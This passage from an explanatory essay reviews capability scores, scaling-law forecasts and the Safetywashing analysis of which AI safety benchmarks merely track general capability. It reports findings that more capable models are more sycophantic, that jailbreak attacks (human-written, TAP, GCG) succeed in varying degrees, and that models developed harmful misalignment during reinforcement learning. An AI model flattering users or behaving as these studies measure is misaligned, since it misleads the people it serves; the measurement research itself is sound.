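The higher forecast, 87%, was close. Anthropic reported 80.9% for Claude Opus 4.5 in November 2025, and the miss of about six points is smaller than the method's average in the backtest. The lower forecast, 54%, was more than 20 points below the 77.2% that Anthropic had already reported for Claude Sonnet 4.5 in September 2025. Anthropic's scaffold, little more than a command line and a file editor, was not the same as the one Pimpale and colleagues used, but it was similarly simple. They had warned that models trained to reason at length before answering might progress faster, because nearly all their data came from models that had improved through more pretraining.

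In February 2026, OpenAI said that models had seen some of the benchmark's problems in training and that many of the tests it audited rejected correct solutions (Epoch AI, *SWE-bench Verified*, 2026). Leaked problems raise scores, while faulty tests lower them and put the real ceiling below 100%. Pimpale and colleagues set their curve's ceiling at exactly 100%, so it would have predicted scores that were too high near the top even if they had forecast the models' ability perfectly. The six-point miss is therefore weak evidence about how well they forecast that ability.

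Some of their other forecasts are too imprecise to be very useful. They expected models to match human experts on RE-Bench, a test of machine learning research engineering, around December 2026, but their 95% interval ran from August 2025 to May 2033.

### The upper edge of performance

Zhang, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities*, again used training compute as the horizontal axis. Models post-trained from the same base model can score very differently, so they asked how high a score a developer can reasonably expect to reach with good post-training, given the base model's training compute. They used about 5,000 existing results and evaluated over 2,000 more models on the same six benchmarks as Pimpale and colleagues' backtest.

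They fit a curve to the 0.98 quantile, the score that 98% of models with a given amount of compute do not exceed. They don't use the maximum because it rises as more people submit models, even if models aren't getting better, and because a single freak result can set it. For example, one model built on Llama 3.2 1B, with "Benchmaxx" in its name, scored 83% on BIG-Bench Hard and 48% on the hardest MATH problems, while the next best models with the same base scored 36% and 8%.

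To find the quantile, Zhang and colleagues penalise errors unequally:

penalty = 0.98 × gap, if a model scores above the curve

penalty = 0.02 × gap, if it scores below

Raising the curve slightly reduces the total penalty by 0.98 per unit of movement for each model above it and increases the penalty by 0.02 for each model below it. The two effects balance when 2% of the models are above the curve and 98% are below. The curve is logistic, with an adjustable floor and ceiling. At 10²⁴ FLOPs, slightly more than the compute used to train Llama 2 70B, it reaches 83% on IFEval, a test of following precise instructions, and 54% on the hardest MATH problems.

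Zhang and colleagues then divided the models into four periods, the first ending in June 2024 and the last in March 2025. They fitted the curve to the models in one period and measured what share of the models in the next fell at or below it. If nothing has changed, that share should be 98%. They counted only models in the range of compute that both periods share, so this tests whether a curve lasts over time but does not test whether it holds for larger models.

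The curve still held on BIG-Bench Hard, GPQA, MMLU-Pro and MuSR (multi-step reasoning about short stories), where the share of models at or below it was within 2 points of the intended 98%. That is less precise than it sounds, because a share of 96% would mean that twice as many models exceeded the curve as intended, and the share can't be more than 2 points too high. Across all six benchmarks, the logistic curve was off by an average of 2.2 points, compared with 3.6 for a flat line that ignored compute.

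On the hardest MATH problems, later models beat the curve more often than intended, especially between the first two periods. IFEval showed a weaker version of the same drift. An unsigned reproduction of *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities*, based on the released data, found that about 4.5% of models beat the curve on these two benchmarks, more than twice the intended share. On the four stable benchmarks, about 0.6% did.

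Curves fitted to the old leaderboard still marked the upper limit of performance on most benchmarks for newer models, released up to March 2026, including new families such as Qwen3 and Gemma 3. Mathematics was again the main exception, and most of the improvement there came from models with a lot of compute.

Post-training probably explains much of the difference. Base models already score close to the upper edge on MMLU-Pro, which mostly tests knowledge, so post-training adds little. They score far below it on MATH and IFEval, the two benchmarks that drifted, so post-training makes the most difference there. Post-training methods were changing quickly during these years.

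### Known kinds of model and new recipes

Most of the successes above involve bigger versions of familiar models, rather than models trained with recipes that nobody had used when the curve was fitted. Of the 30 models in Ruan and colleagues' default test set, 17 are larger members of families that also appear among the 47 weaker models used in the fit. Another nine belong to new families from Meta or Alibaba, whose other models were in the fit. Only four, from Mistral and 01.AI, come from developers with no models in the fit.

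Lourie, Hu and Cho, in *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, reanalysed existing data on predicting large models' task performance from smaller ones. They found predictable scaling in only 39% of cases, and seemingly harmless changes to the experimental set-up could alter the trend completely. They did not test capability scores, but their result is a reason to doubt that a few well-chosen tasks represent the rest.

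If a new training recipe makes models better at everything for the same compute, a curve based on compute fails but one based on capability scores does not. On BIG-Bench Hard with chain-of-thought, for example, the compute curve mispredicted the phi models and the capability curve did not. A new recipe can also make predictions fail in a second way, which capability scores do not prevent.

The other kind of recipe improves the target task much more than the benchmarks behind the capability scores. If a developer found a way to train models specifically on long mathematical proofs, and no input benchmark tested mathematics, the capability scores would barely move and the curve would predict far too little improvement. The drift that Zhang and colleagues found shows that one ability can improve faster than the others within a few months. It doesn't show that capability scores have missed such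 a change, because that study's curve uses compute, and a capability score that included a good mathematics test might have followed the change.

The input benchmarks also become less informative over time. Six of the eight that Ruan and colleagues used came from the first version of a public leaderboard. Zhang and colleagues fitted curves to that leaderboard and found that top scores on five of its six benchmarks, all but MMLU, had nearly stopped rising with compute while it was still running. They attribute this to the benchmarks' age or to contamination. Repeating the 2024 procedure on current models with the same inputs would produce capability scores that barely separate the best models.

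Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that a new kind of recipe could raise the upper edge at every level of compute. Their method would detect this when more models than expected landed above the old curve, and they would then fit a new one. But that requires testing a good number of models made with the new recipe, so the warning comes after the first of them have been released.

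## What does the capability score measure?

A capability score measures whatever the chosen benchmarks have in common across the chosen models. Much of that is the advantage of large models over small ones, but the score also contains information that size does not. If the score were only a stand-in for parameter count, a finding that more capable models deceive more often would show only that larger models do.

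People who do well on one mental test tend to do well on others. Psychologists explain this using factor analysis, in which they suppose that a few hidden abilities, called factors, influence many test scores. In 2023, David Ilić applied the method to language models and found that one factor explained about 85% of the variance in leaderboard scores. In *Revealing the structure of language model capabilities* (2023), Burnell, Hao and colleagues analysed 29 models on 27 tasks and found three factors, which they interpreted as comprehension, reasoning and language modelling (predicting the next word).

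The factors depend heavily on which models are in the sample. On the reasoning factor, two large versions of OpenAI's InstructGPT scored 3.6 and 3.1, and the next best model scored 1.0. Those two models account for about 78% of the variation in the reasoning scores, so the factor mostly separates them from the other 27. Both were trained with instruction tuning and reinforcement learning, so the factor may partly reflect OpenAI's post-training. The three-factor model also fitted the data poorly, which Burnell and colleagues expected with so few AI models. A second method better suited to small samples gave similar factors.

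Instruction-tuned models also tended to score higher on the reasoning factor (a correlation of 0.44) and lower on the language modelling factor (−0.50). A single score would average these opposite differences and hide both.

### Is it just a proxy for size?

Kearns argues that the dominant component in observational scaling is largely a proxy for parameter count. The evidence comes from the scores of 4,395 open models on 19 subtasks of BIG-Bench Hard, taken from a public leaderboard. In tests that each left out one subtask, the first principal component always explained at least 73% of the variance. In one typical case, parameter count accounted for 53% of the variation in the models' scores on that component, although the component was calculated without any information about size.

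The other criticism concerns measurement error, which factor analysis includes and principal component analysis leaves out:

factor analysis: benchmark scores = weights × abilities + error

principal component analysis: benchmark scores ≈ weights × components

Factor analysis estimates how much of each subtask's variation is specific to that subtask, and excludes that part from the abilities it infers. Kearns expected capability scores calculated without this step to fit the chosen benchmarks too closely and predict results on new ones less well.

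The proposed alternative, the structured capabilities model, combines factor analysis with a scaling law:

capabilities = *w* × log(parameters) + the model's own deviation

transformed benchmark scores = weights × capabilities + error

Size affects the benchmark scores only through the capabilities, and two models of the same size can still differ. The transformation removes the score expected from guessing and converts the rest to log-odds, which gives the relationship its S-shape. Kearns used five capabilities.

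To compare the methods, Kearns hid one subtask at a time and estimated each model's capabilities from the other 18. Kearns then related those capabilities to scores on the hidden subtask, using the 80% of models that scored lowest on it, and predicted the scores of the top 20%. The table gives the mean squared error on those top models, in log-odds units. The last column leaves out Temporal sequences, a puzzle about the timing of events, whose scores all three methods predicted very badly.

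| Method | All 19 subtasks | Without Temporal sequences |
|---|---|---|
| Structured capabilities | 1.16 | 0.89 |
| Observational scaling law | 1.47 | 0.99 |
| Parameter count alone | 3.56 | 2.35 |

The structured model had a lower average error than the observational scaling law, but about 70% of the difference came from that one puzzle. Its error was lower on 12 of the 19 subtasks. The difference in average error was not statistically significant (*p* = 0.64) in a test that treats the two sets of errors as unrelated, although they come from the same subtasks. Pairing the errors by subtask gives a *p*-value of about 0.18, which is still not significant.

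Even if the structured model had clearly outperformed the other model, it would have been hard to tell why, because any of three differences could have helped. The structured model has an error term, uses parameter counts, and estimates capabilities from transformed scores, whereas the other model uses raw scores.

The claim about size has a similar problem. In an ordinary factor analysis of the raw scores, one factor explained 72% of the variance that the subtasks shared. In the structured model, the two largest factors explained 41% and 36%, and Kearns concludes that size had created the illusion of a single dominant factor. But a version with transformed scores and no size term gave almost the same result, 41% and 37%, so the transformation seems to have broken up the dominant factor, and adding size changed little.

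The same experiment provides the best evidence that the score measures more than size. Capability scores from principal component analysis predicted better than parameter count on all 19 subtasks. After Kearns removed the part of each score that size predicted, the average correlation between subtasks fell only from 0.64 to 0.48. Some models are therefore better than others of the same size, and their advantage carries over from one task to another, as one would expect of an ability. Part of that advantage may still be skill with the multiple-choice format, which all 19 subtasks use.

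Ruan and colleagues assume that capability rises with compute within each family, so their method also predicts some correlation between the capability score and model size. This correlation becomes a problem when a researcher wants to explain a behaviour, because larger models may differ from smaller ones in other ways, such as how much safety training they received. If the behaviour correlates with the capability score, that correlation alone can't show whether capability or one of these other differences is the cause.

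### Putting models on one scale

Unlike principal component analysis, the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), published by the research institute Epoch AI, doesn't need a complete table of scores. It uses item response theory, which, as Epoch AI explains, came from educational testing as a way to compare students who had sat different exams. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, set out the basic formula:

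score of model *m* on benchmark *b* = σ(α_b (C_m − D_b))

C_m is the model's ability, D_b is the benchmark's difficulty, and α_b is the slope, which controls how quickly scores rise with ability. When ability equals difficulty, the predicted score is 50%. For example, Epoch AI's *Interpreting ECI* lists GPT-5 mini at medium reasoning with an index of about 142 and scores of 78% on a mock mathematics olympiad qualifier and 19% on FrontierMath, a set of much harder problems. A single ability can produce both scores if it is higher than the first test's difficulty and lower than the second's.

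Overlapping results make it possible to compare models that have no test in common. Suppose an old model scored 50% on an easy test, its only test, and a new model scored 50% on a hard test, also its only one. These results alone don't show which model is better. But suppose a third model scored 88% on the easy test and 50% on the hard one. If the slope of the easy test is 2, the third model's ability is 1 unit above that test's difficulty, because σ(2 × 1) is about 0.88. Its 50% on the hard test means its ability equals that test's difficulty. The hard test is therefore 1 unit harder than the easy one, and the new model is 1 unit more capable than the old one.

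Ho and colleagues fitted the abilities, difficulties and slopes for 179 models and 38 benchmarks at once, minimising the squared gaps between predicted and actual scores. They had 1,324 scores, which filled only 19% of the model-by-benchmark table. They kept only models with results on at least four benchmarks, so that the scores would link models and benchmarks strongly enough.

The units are arbitrary, because adding the same amount to every ability and every difficulty doesn't change any prediction. Ho and colleagues set the difficulty of one benchmark, WinoGrande, to 0 and its slope to 1. The published index instead sets Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. Epoch AI says the index now covers 41 benchmarks.

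This score, too, reflects more than the resources used for training. Ho and colleagues estimate that the ability of frontier models rose by 0.55 units a year, and that better algorithms would have raised it by about 0.3 units a year even if training compute had stayed the same. The second figure is uncertain (roughly 0.1 to 0.5) because it relies on only three Llama families to estimate the effect of compute.

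A single number leaves out what each developer's models are especially good at. Claude Sonnet 4.5 did better than its overall ability predicted on the coding benchmark SWE-bench Verified, while several Claude models did worse than predicted on GeoBench, which tests understanding of images. Google's Gemini models tended to show the opposite. Epoch AI also warns that highly specialised models may get a low index despite being very capable in their own field.

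The capability score also depends on which benchmarks are included. The method uses average scores rather than answers to individual questions, so splitting one benchmark into two would roughly double its weight. Ho and colleagues tested the effect of benchmark choice by dropping random sets of benchmarks 100 times. In 95% of cases, the estimated rate of progress stayed between 0.43 and 0.64 units a year. The overall trend is therefore fairly stable, but individual models could still change rank.

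Averages also make ability look simpler than it is. In *Messier*, Krsteski, Meyer and colleagues (2026) built their own capability scores from 30 agent benchmarks, and their ranking of models correlated at 0.84 with the ECI ranking. But they also cite one analysis that found about five times as many dimensions in individual task results as in benchmark averages, and another in which models with identical accuracy disagreed on 16% to 66% of the questions.

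Epoch AI concentrates on testing frontier models, and its *Introducing the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)* describes the coverage of smaller ones as "spottier". A researcher studying small open models may therefore have to run the missing benchmarks and fit the formula again.

### What agreement with Chatbot Arena shows

If the index measures general ability, it should agree with measures built in other ways. *Frontier Lag* (Gringras and Salahshoor, 2026) compared it with Chatbot Arena's Elo ratings, which are based on people's votes, and found a correlation of 0.93 across 53 models (95% interval 0.89 to 0.96). This is good evidence that the index doesn't merely reflect Epoch AI's choice of benchmarks, since the votes don't depend on those benchmarks.

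However, the 53 models range from weak to very strong, and almost any two measures of quality will agree over such a wide range. A correlation of 0.93 leaves about 13% of the variance unexplained. With the same scatter, a group of models whose ECI scores were only a fifth as spread out would show a correlation of about 0.46. The index could therefore reliably separate old models from new ones but rank this year's models poorly.

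A result from Gringras and Salahshoor suggests this kind of problem. For several thousand published papers, they compared the model each paper tested with a stronger one from the same family that was already available. The median gap was 12.6 points on the ECI and 112 points on Chatbot Arena, but zero on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index. They don't explain the zero, which may come from a few much-studied pairs of models. Still, scales that give similar results overall can give different results for models from the same family.

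The agreement also doesn't show that the index predicts any particular behaviour. Gringras and Salahshoor did not test the index task by task, and they warn against using it to predict performance on specific tasks.

### How noise flattens a slope

Every capability score contains some noise, because a different set of questions or a different prompt would have given a slightly different result. When the score is on the horizontal axis, this random noise makes the relationship harder to see and also makes the fitted line too flat.

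In an invented example, four models' resistance to attacks depends entirely on their true ability, and each extra point of ability adds half a percentage point of resistance. The benchmark scores are 10 points too high for two of the models and 10 points too low for the other two.

| Model | True ability | Measured ability | Attacks resisted |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 40 | 30 | 20% |
| B | 40 | 50 | 20% |
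| C | 60 | 50 | 30% |
| D | 60 | 70 | 30% |

Resistance rises by 10 percentage points over 20 points of true ability, a slope of 0.5. When plotted against measured ability, the same rise is spread over 40 points, from model A at 30 to model D at 70. The best-fitting line then has a slope of 0.25, half the true value, even though the noise averages zero.

For a straight line, the general rule is:

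fitted slope ≈ true slope × reliability

reliability = variance of true ability / (variance of true ability + variance of noise)

In the example, both variances are 100, so the reliability is 0.5. A logistic curve flattens similarly, but the rule is only approximate for it. The rule assumes that noise in the capability score is unrelated to true ability and to the behaviour. Noise in the behaviour makes the slope less certain but doesn't flatten it on average.

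The same amount of noise flattens the fitted slope more when the models have similar abilities. If the noise has a variance of 100 and the true abilities in a large, varied sample have a variance of 900, the reliability is 0.9, and the fitted slope is close to the true one. But if the true abilities within one family of models have a variance of only 100, the reliability within that family is 0.5. Even if capability had exactly the same effect in both groups, the fitted slope within the family would be little more than half as steep as the one in the large sample.

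The flattened line is the right one to use for predicting a new model's behaviour from an equally noisy score, since an unusually high score is probably partly luck. But it underestimates how much behaviour changes with true ability.

Using more benchmarks makes the capability score more reliable, because independent errors tend to cancel out. A researcher can estimate the reliability by dividing the benchmarks into two halves and calculating a score from each. If the two scores correlate at 0.8, the standard formula for combining two halves gives the full set a reliability of 2 × 0.8 / (1 + 0.8), or about 0.89. Dividing the fitted slope by this reliability corrects for the flattening caused by random error in the score. However, the correction misses any error that both halves share, such as a model's trouble with multiple-choice formats.

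### When the target is part of the score

Shared errors can also make the relationship between the capability score and a behaviour look too strong. If the score includes the benchmark used to measure the behaviour, a lucky result on that benchmark raises both the score and the measured behaviour.

An average of several benchmarks correlates with each of them even when the benchmarks are unrelated, because each one is part of the average. If eight uncorrelated benchmarks have equal spread, their average has a correlation of about 0.35 (1 divided by the square root of 8) with each one.

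The size of this effect varies between benchmarks. In Ruan and colleagues' analysis, TruthfulQA has weights of 0.08, 0.19 and −0.27 on the three components. If a model gains one point on TruthfulQA by luck and the weights are held fixed, the TruthfulQA score predicted from those components rises by the sum of the squared weights, which is 0.12 points. The same calculation for GSM8K gives 0.61 points.

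In Burnell and colleagues' analysis, TruthfulQA has the largest weight of all 27 tasks on the reasoning factor. BBQ, a test of social bias, ranks second, ahead of both mathematics tests. If someone used that factor as a capability score and found that it predicted truthfulness, the result would mostly reflect how the factor was built. The two analyses differ partly because factor analysis puts all tasks on the same scale, while Ruan and colleagues gave more weight to benchmarks whose scores varied widely. The samples also differ, since Ruan and colleagues used only base models.

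The obvious remedy is to recalculate the score without the target benchmark. Ho and colleagues' list doesn't include TruthfulQA, but it does include Cybench, a set of hacking challenges, so a study of whether general capability predicts hacking ability should leave Cybench out of the score. This is easy because the code is public and the fit usually takes a few seconds, but anyone who just copies the published index gets a score that includes Cybench.

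Benchmarks closely related to the target cause the same problem. Across Burnell and colleagues' 29 models, scores on TruthfulQA and BBQ had a correlation of 0.96, so removing one and keeping the other would change little. But TruthfulQA had a correlation of 0.92 with GSM8K, and removing every benchmark that correlates strongly with the target would leave almost no measure of capability. A reasonable rule is to remove benchmarks that test the same behaviour as the target and keep those that merely correlate with it. In doubtful cases, the researcher can fit the curve with and without the benchmark. If the relationship appears only when the benchmark is included, it probably comes from the overlap.

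## Which safety benchmarks mostly track general capability?

*Safetywashing* (Ren, Basart and colleagues, 2024), the first broad application of capability scores to safety, found that about half of the safety benchmarks then in common use mostly tracked general capability. Tests of truthfulness, moral knowledge and helpfulness ranked models in much the same order as tests of mathematics and general knowledge. Scores on tests of bias and of resistance to jailbreaks (prompts designed to get past a model's safety training) mostly did not track capability. More capable models scored as less safe on tests of flattery and of knowledge useful for building weapons.

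Ren and colleagues use "safetywashing" to mean presenting gains in capability as progress on safety. For example, when a developer trains a bigger model and announces a better truthfulness score, the improvement may reflect only the model's size. Ren and colleagues looked for the benchmarks that make this possible. Their results also matter for observational scaling, because they show which safety scores could be predicted from a capability score.

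### How the test works

Ren and colleagues collected scores for 27 base models and 26 chat models, all open-weight, on twelve capability benchmarks, including MMLU, GSM8K and MedQA (medical exam questions). Unlike Ruan and colleagues, they rescaled the benchmarks to have equal spread. They then took the first principal component as the capability score. It accounted for 78% of the variance among the base models and 71% among the chat models. None of the twelve is a safety benchmark, so the capability score does not include any of the safety results it is compared with.

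They then adjusted the sign of each safety benchmark's scores so that higher meant safer, and calculated the benchmark's Spearman correlation with the capability score. This correlation depends only on how the two scores rank the models. It is 1 if the rankings are identical, −1 if one is the reverse of the other, and around 0 if they are unrelated.

They did the same with training compute, which they could obtain or estimate for 21 of the 26 chat models. This second check adds limited new evidence because compute and the capability score had a correlation of 0.965 among the base models, so they give almost the same ranking. The large gaps between compute and ability in Ruan and colleagues' data involved models such as phi, Pythia and BLOOM, none of which are in this sample.

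Ren and colleagues decided what counts as a high correlation by checking how strongly the capability benchmarks correlate with each other. Among chat models, the average was 0.675, with a standard deviation of 0.143. They treat anything below 0.40 as low.

The first yardstick is lenient because it compares pairs of single tests, and a single test usually correlates more strongly with an average of twelve tests than with any one of them. The twelve capability benchmarks had correlations of 0.62 to 0.90 with the capability score, with an average of 0.83. That average is somewhat too high a standard, because each benchmark is part of the score. A fair standard is probably somewhere between the first yardstick and 0.83.

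### Results by area

The table gives the results for chat models. "High" means 0.53 or more, which is no more than one standard deviation below the 0.675 average. "Low" means between −0.40 and 0.40.

| Area | Benchmark | Correlation with capability | Correlation with compute | Level |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human preference | MT-Bench | 0.79 | 0.80 | High |
| Human preference | Chatbot Arena | 0.62 | 0.62 | High |
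| Machine ethics | ETHICS (recognising what is moral) | 0.82 | 0.82 | High |
| Machine ethics | MACHIAVELLI (conduct in text adventures) | −0.50 | −0.32 | Negative |
| Sycophancy | Repeating the user's preferred answer | −0.67 | −0.67 | Negative |
| Bias | BBQ, answerable questions | 0.77 | not given | High |
| Bias | BBQ, ambiguous questions | −0.37 | −0.18 | Low |
| Bias | CrowS-Pairs (stereotypes) | 0.29 | 0.03 | Low |
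| Bias | Discrim-Eval (unequal decisions) | 0.33 | 0.34 | Low |
| Truthfulness | TruthfulQA, multiple choice | 0.81 | 0.83 | High |
| Scalable oversight | GPQA | 0.78 | 0.77 | High |
| Scalable oversight | QuALITY (questions on long texts) | 0.89 | 0.92 | High |
| Calibration | Brier score | 0.96 | not given | High |
| Calibration | RMS calibration error | 0.20 | not given | Low |
| Adversarial robustness | ANLI (questions that fooled older models) | 0.82 | 0.86 | High |
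| Adversarial robustness | AdvGLUE++ (altered wording) | 0.46 | 0.49 | Middling |
| Adversarial robustness | Jailbreaks written by people | −0.31 | −0.15 | Low |
| Adversarial robustness | TAP (jailbreaks written by a model) | −0.43 | −0.23 | Negative |
| Adversarial robustness | GCG (strings found by optimisation) | −0.28 | −0.09 | Low |
| Weaponisation knowledge | WMDP, biology | −0.88 | −0.91 | Negative |

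The calibration figures are correlations with MMLU accuracy instead of with the capability score. Scalable oversight is research on supervising models that know more than their supervisors. It appears in the table because its researchers run experiments on these two datasets, which are hard question-answering tests.

A benchmark's safety area is a poor guide to whether it tracks general capability. ANLI and the jailbreak tests both come under adversarial robustness, but only ANLI tracks capability. Results also differ between BBQ's two kinds of question. Answerable questions come with a passage that contains the answer, so they are close to a reading comprehension test. Ambiguous questions can't be answered from the passage, and a model that names a person anyway may be relying on a stereotype. The correlation with capability is strongly positive for answerable questions and slightly negative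 for ambiguous ones.

Benchmarks of what a model knows also relate to capability differently from benchmarks of what it tends to do. ETHICS tests an ability, recognising that something is wrong. The sycophancy and MACHIAVELLI benchmarks test propensities, and scores on neither improve with capability. Ren and colleagues mention this pattern but warn against relying on it without measuring each benchmark's correlation with capability, which is sensible because the pattern rests on three benchmarks.

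Even the scoring rule can decide the result, as the two calibration measures show. A model is well calibrated if it is right 70% of the time when it says it is 70% sure. The Brier score mixes this with accuracy:

Brier score = calibration error + average of *p*(1 − *p*)

*p* is the share of answers that are right at each level of confidence. Suppose one model gets 95% of questions right and assigns 95% confidence to every answer, while another gets 60% right and assigns 60%. Both are perfectly calibrated, so the first term is zero for each. The second term is 0.95 × 0.05, or about 0.05, for the first model and 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.24 for the second. The second model's score is about five times as bad because it gets fewer answers right. RMS calibration error leaves out the second term, but its correlation with accuracy is not always low. On PIQA, a test of everyday physical reasoning, the correlation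 was 0.48, above Ren and colleagues' own cutoff.

TruthfulQA's correlation with capability also depends on how answers are scored. When models wrote their own answers and a judge marked only whether they were true, the correlation was 0.33. It rose to 0.73 when the answers also had to be informative. "I have no comment" counts as true but not informative, so a weak model can look truthful by declining to answer. The same problem affects newer tests such as R-Judge, which asks models to spot unsafe behaviour in records of AI agents. In *Safety, or Just Capability?*, Wang, Han and colleagues (2026) found that R-Judge's correlation with MMLU was 0.76 under one scoring rule and 0.16 under another.

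### What each sign means

A high positive correlation between a safety benchmark and general capability has two possible explanations. The benchmark may only measure general capability, or it may measure a real safety property that improves as models become more capable. We can't tell which from the correlation alone.

A negative correlation means that more capable models get less safe scores, which can also happen for different reasons. WMDP is a multiple-choice test of hazardous knowledge in biology, chemistry and cybersecurity. Ren and colleagues counted wrong answers as safe, which almost guarantees a strongly negative correlation because the test measures ability. The correlation confirms that more capable models know more that someone could misuse, but not that they would share it. The result for sycophancy is more surprising, because agreeing with the user isn't obviously an ability.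 This may be because a model must first work out what the user wants to hear, and more capable models are better at that.

Ren and colleagues describe the correlations for MACHIAVELLI and all three kinds of jailbreak as low. "Moderately negative" would be more accurate for MACHIAVELLI (−0.50) and TAP (−0.43), because both correlations are further from zero than 0.40.

For forecasting, the size of a benchmark's correlation with capability matters more than its sign. A curve based on capability should predict WMDP scores about as well as GPQA scores, even though the two move in opposite directions as capability increases. It would do badly on human-written jailbreaks, where a correlation of −0.31 means the capability ranking accounts for only about 10% of the variation in the safety ranking.

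Spearman correlation also ignores how much the scores change. If every step up in capability raised a safety score by a tenth of a point, the correlation would be 1, but the improvement would be too small for a developer to advertise. Ren and colleagues therefore say that a benchmark is open to safetywashing when both the correlation and the slope are high. In a comment on their blog post *The Bitter Lesson for AI Safety Research* (adamk, Ren and colleagues, 2024), nostalgebraist complained that the paper never defines this slope, and suggested reporting how widely the scores vary between models. Co-author adamk agreed that this would be a more natural description.

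### Why a low correlation does not make a benchmark good

Ren and colleagues acknowledge that a low correlation with capability is no evidence of a benchmark's quality. A poor benchmark can have a low correlation for several reasons. For example, one that scored models by tossing coins would have a correlation of about zero.

Noise is the simplest reason a safety benchmark might show a low correlation with capability. Suppose the true correlation between a safety property and capability is 0.8, but three-quarters of the variance in the benchmark's scores is noise. The observed correlation would be about 0.8 × √0.25 = 0.4, on the border of what Ren and colleagues call low. The correlation can also be low because the benchmark is too easy. Most models scored close to 100% on MoralChoice, a test of moral judgement, which leaves little variation to correlate with capability.

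Chance can also affect these correlations, because the sample has only 26 models. An observed correlation of 0.40 has a 95% confidence interval from about 0 to 0.7. The real uncertainty is probably greater, since this calculation assumes the models are independent, but eight of them are different sizes of Qwen1.5.

A safety benchmark that is precise and independent of capability may still be unrelated to harm. In *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (2026), Yu, Engelmann and colleagues reviewed 210 safety benchmarks and found that measures such as refusal rates often stand in for real-world outcomes without evidence of a link. They note that halving a toxicity score does not necessarily halve the harm. *Safety Training Modulates Harmful Misalignment Under On-Policy RL* (2026) tested for such a link on a small scale, comparing nine existing measures of models with the harmful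 behaviour those models developed during reinforcement learning in three settings. Only four measures showed a relevant correlation, and two of these were capability and model size. The relationship with sycophancy scores was robust in only one setting.

### Objections and replies

Capable models tend to be newer, and newer models may have had more safety work, so a safety score could rise with capability without capability being the cause. A commenter called shash42 made this objection under the blog post, and adamk largely accepted it. adamk replied that the correlations do not show a causal or built-in connection and may not persist in more capable models or in models with new safety techniques. The correlations are meant to give researchers a practical first guess about which safety problems will remain as models grow.

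Results for base models, which have had no safety training after pretraining, help test the objection. Ren and colleagues say that their analysis generally doesn't change much when they use these models, which is true for many benchmarks but not for attacks.

| Benchmark | Base models | Chat models |
|---|---|---|
| ETHICS | 0.70 | 0.82 |
| TruthfulQA, multiple choice | 0.70 | 0.81 |
| Sycophancy | −0.66 | −0.67 |
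| WMDP, all subjects | −0.91 | −0.89 |
| BBQ, ambiguous questions | 0.31 | −0.37 |
| Refusing direct harmful requests | −0.66 | −0.18 |
| Resisting jailbreaks written by people | −0.79 | −0.31 |
| Resisting TAP | −0.79 | −0.43 |

The first two rows are evidence against the objection. Moral knowledge and truthfulness track capability almost as closely in base models as in post-trained ones, so safety training can explain only a small part of the correlation. The last three rows support the objection. Attacks succeeded much more consistently on the more capable base models, probably because these models hadn't been trained to refuse and success depended mainly on whether they could produce the harmful answer. Post-training then weakened the link with capability, as one would expect if developers trained their models to refuse to different degrees. The low correlations for jailbreaks therefore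 partly reflect how a few developers trained their models in 2023 and 2024.

The choice of models also affects the correlation. shash42 pointed out that a benchmark developer who wanted a low correlation could add models with unusually heavy safety training. Honest changes in practice could have a similar effect. If developers began removing hazardous knowledge from their best models, the correlation for WMDP would move from strongly negative towards positive, even with the same questions. Something like this has already happened with refusals. *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (Desai, Truong and colleagues, 2026) reports that Claude Sonnet 4.5 refused 666 of 1,000 WMDP questions. Refusals were counted as wrong answers, so the model could not have scored above 33%, where guessing would score 25%.

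In reply, adamk suggested that the method makes most sense among models trained with the same mix of techniques, or even within a single family. An earlier draft of the paper emphasised this more. The suggestion is good, but it gives up much of the benefit of pooling, since few families have enough models for a useful correlation. The paper only separates base models from chat models, and recommends rechecking the correlations whenever training methods change. Someone could also manipulate the choice of capability benchmarks, although adamk expected that a plain average of the twelve would give very similar results to the principal component.

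The most important disagreement is about what to do with benchmarks that correlate highly with capability, since they can still measure something that matters. A model that repeats fewer medical myths is safer to consult, whatever the reason. Ren and colleagues don't deny this, but they argue that such problems will shrink anyway as developers build more capable models, so safety researchers should spend their limited time on the problems that remain. In the published abstract, they say that safety research should prioritise metrics that do not correlate highly with scale.

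This argument works only if the benchmark captures the whole of the safety property. TruthfulQA mostly tests whether a model knows that a popular belief is false, so better scores are no reason to expect a model to be honest when it could gain by lying. The blog post acknowledges in a footnote that a benchmark with a high correlation may fail to capture how a safety property could diverge from capability. The sensible response would then be to write a better test of honesty rather than conclude that honesty will improve as models become more capable.

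The paper's stated ideal is a training method that makes safety rise with capability. If someone found one, scores on good safety benchmarks would correlate highly with capability, just as scores on mislabelled capability tests do. Telling the two apart would require a closer look at the questions or an experiment that changes the training.

Ren and colleagues limit their claims to benchmarks whose scores researchers try to improve. They exclude diagnostic benchmarks, which show whether a model has reached some level of ability. Tracking capability closely is not a flaw in a benchmark that a government uses to find out whether a model could help someone make a pathogen.

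The paper goes too far, however, in concluding that intuitive arguments are a poor guide to which benchmarks track capability. For most areas, it lists arguments for and against working on them and then reports the correlations with capability, but it gives no predictions written down beforehand. A careful reader of the questions would have guessed many of the results, such as the high correlation for answerable BBQ questions.

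### Repeating the test on newer models

Desai and colleagues did the main repeat on newer models, running 53 instruction-tuned models from 31 families on 56 benchmarks. They dropped four benchmarks that were too easy and four on which answer formatting had distorted the rankings. They correlated the models' rankings on every pair of the remaining 48 benchmarks instead of calculating a single capability score, and they grouped the benchmarks by what they are supposed to measure.

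Benchmarks of ethics, bias, privacy and unsafe behaviour correlated more strongly with capability benchmarks than with each other. This agrees with Ren and colleagues on ethics, but the effect is small. Ignoring signs, the average correlation was 0.04 higher with capability benchmarks than with other kinds of safety benchmark, and 0.06 higher among models released from October 2024 onwards. Privacy and unsafe behaviour had strong negative correlations with capability. The unsafe behaviour group combines WMDP with sycophancy and a test of attitudes linked to advanced AI risk, so this result can't show whether sycophancy alone still worsens with capability. The blog post's prediction was that it might stop doing so, because TruthfulQA also tracked scale less closely among weaker models.

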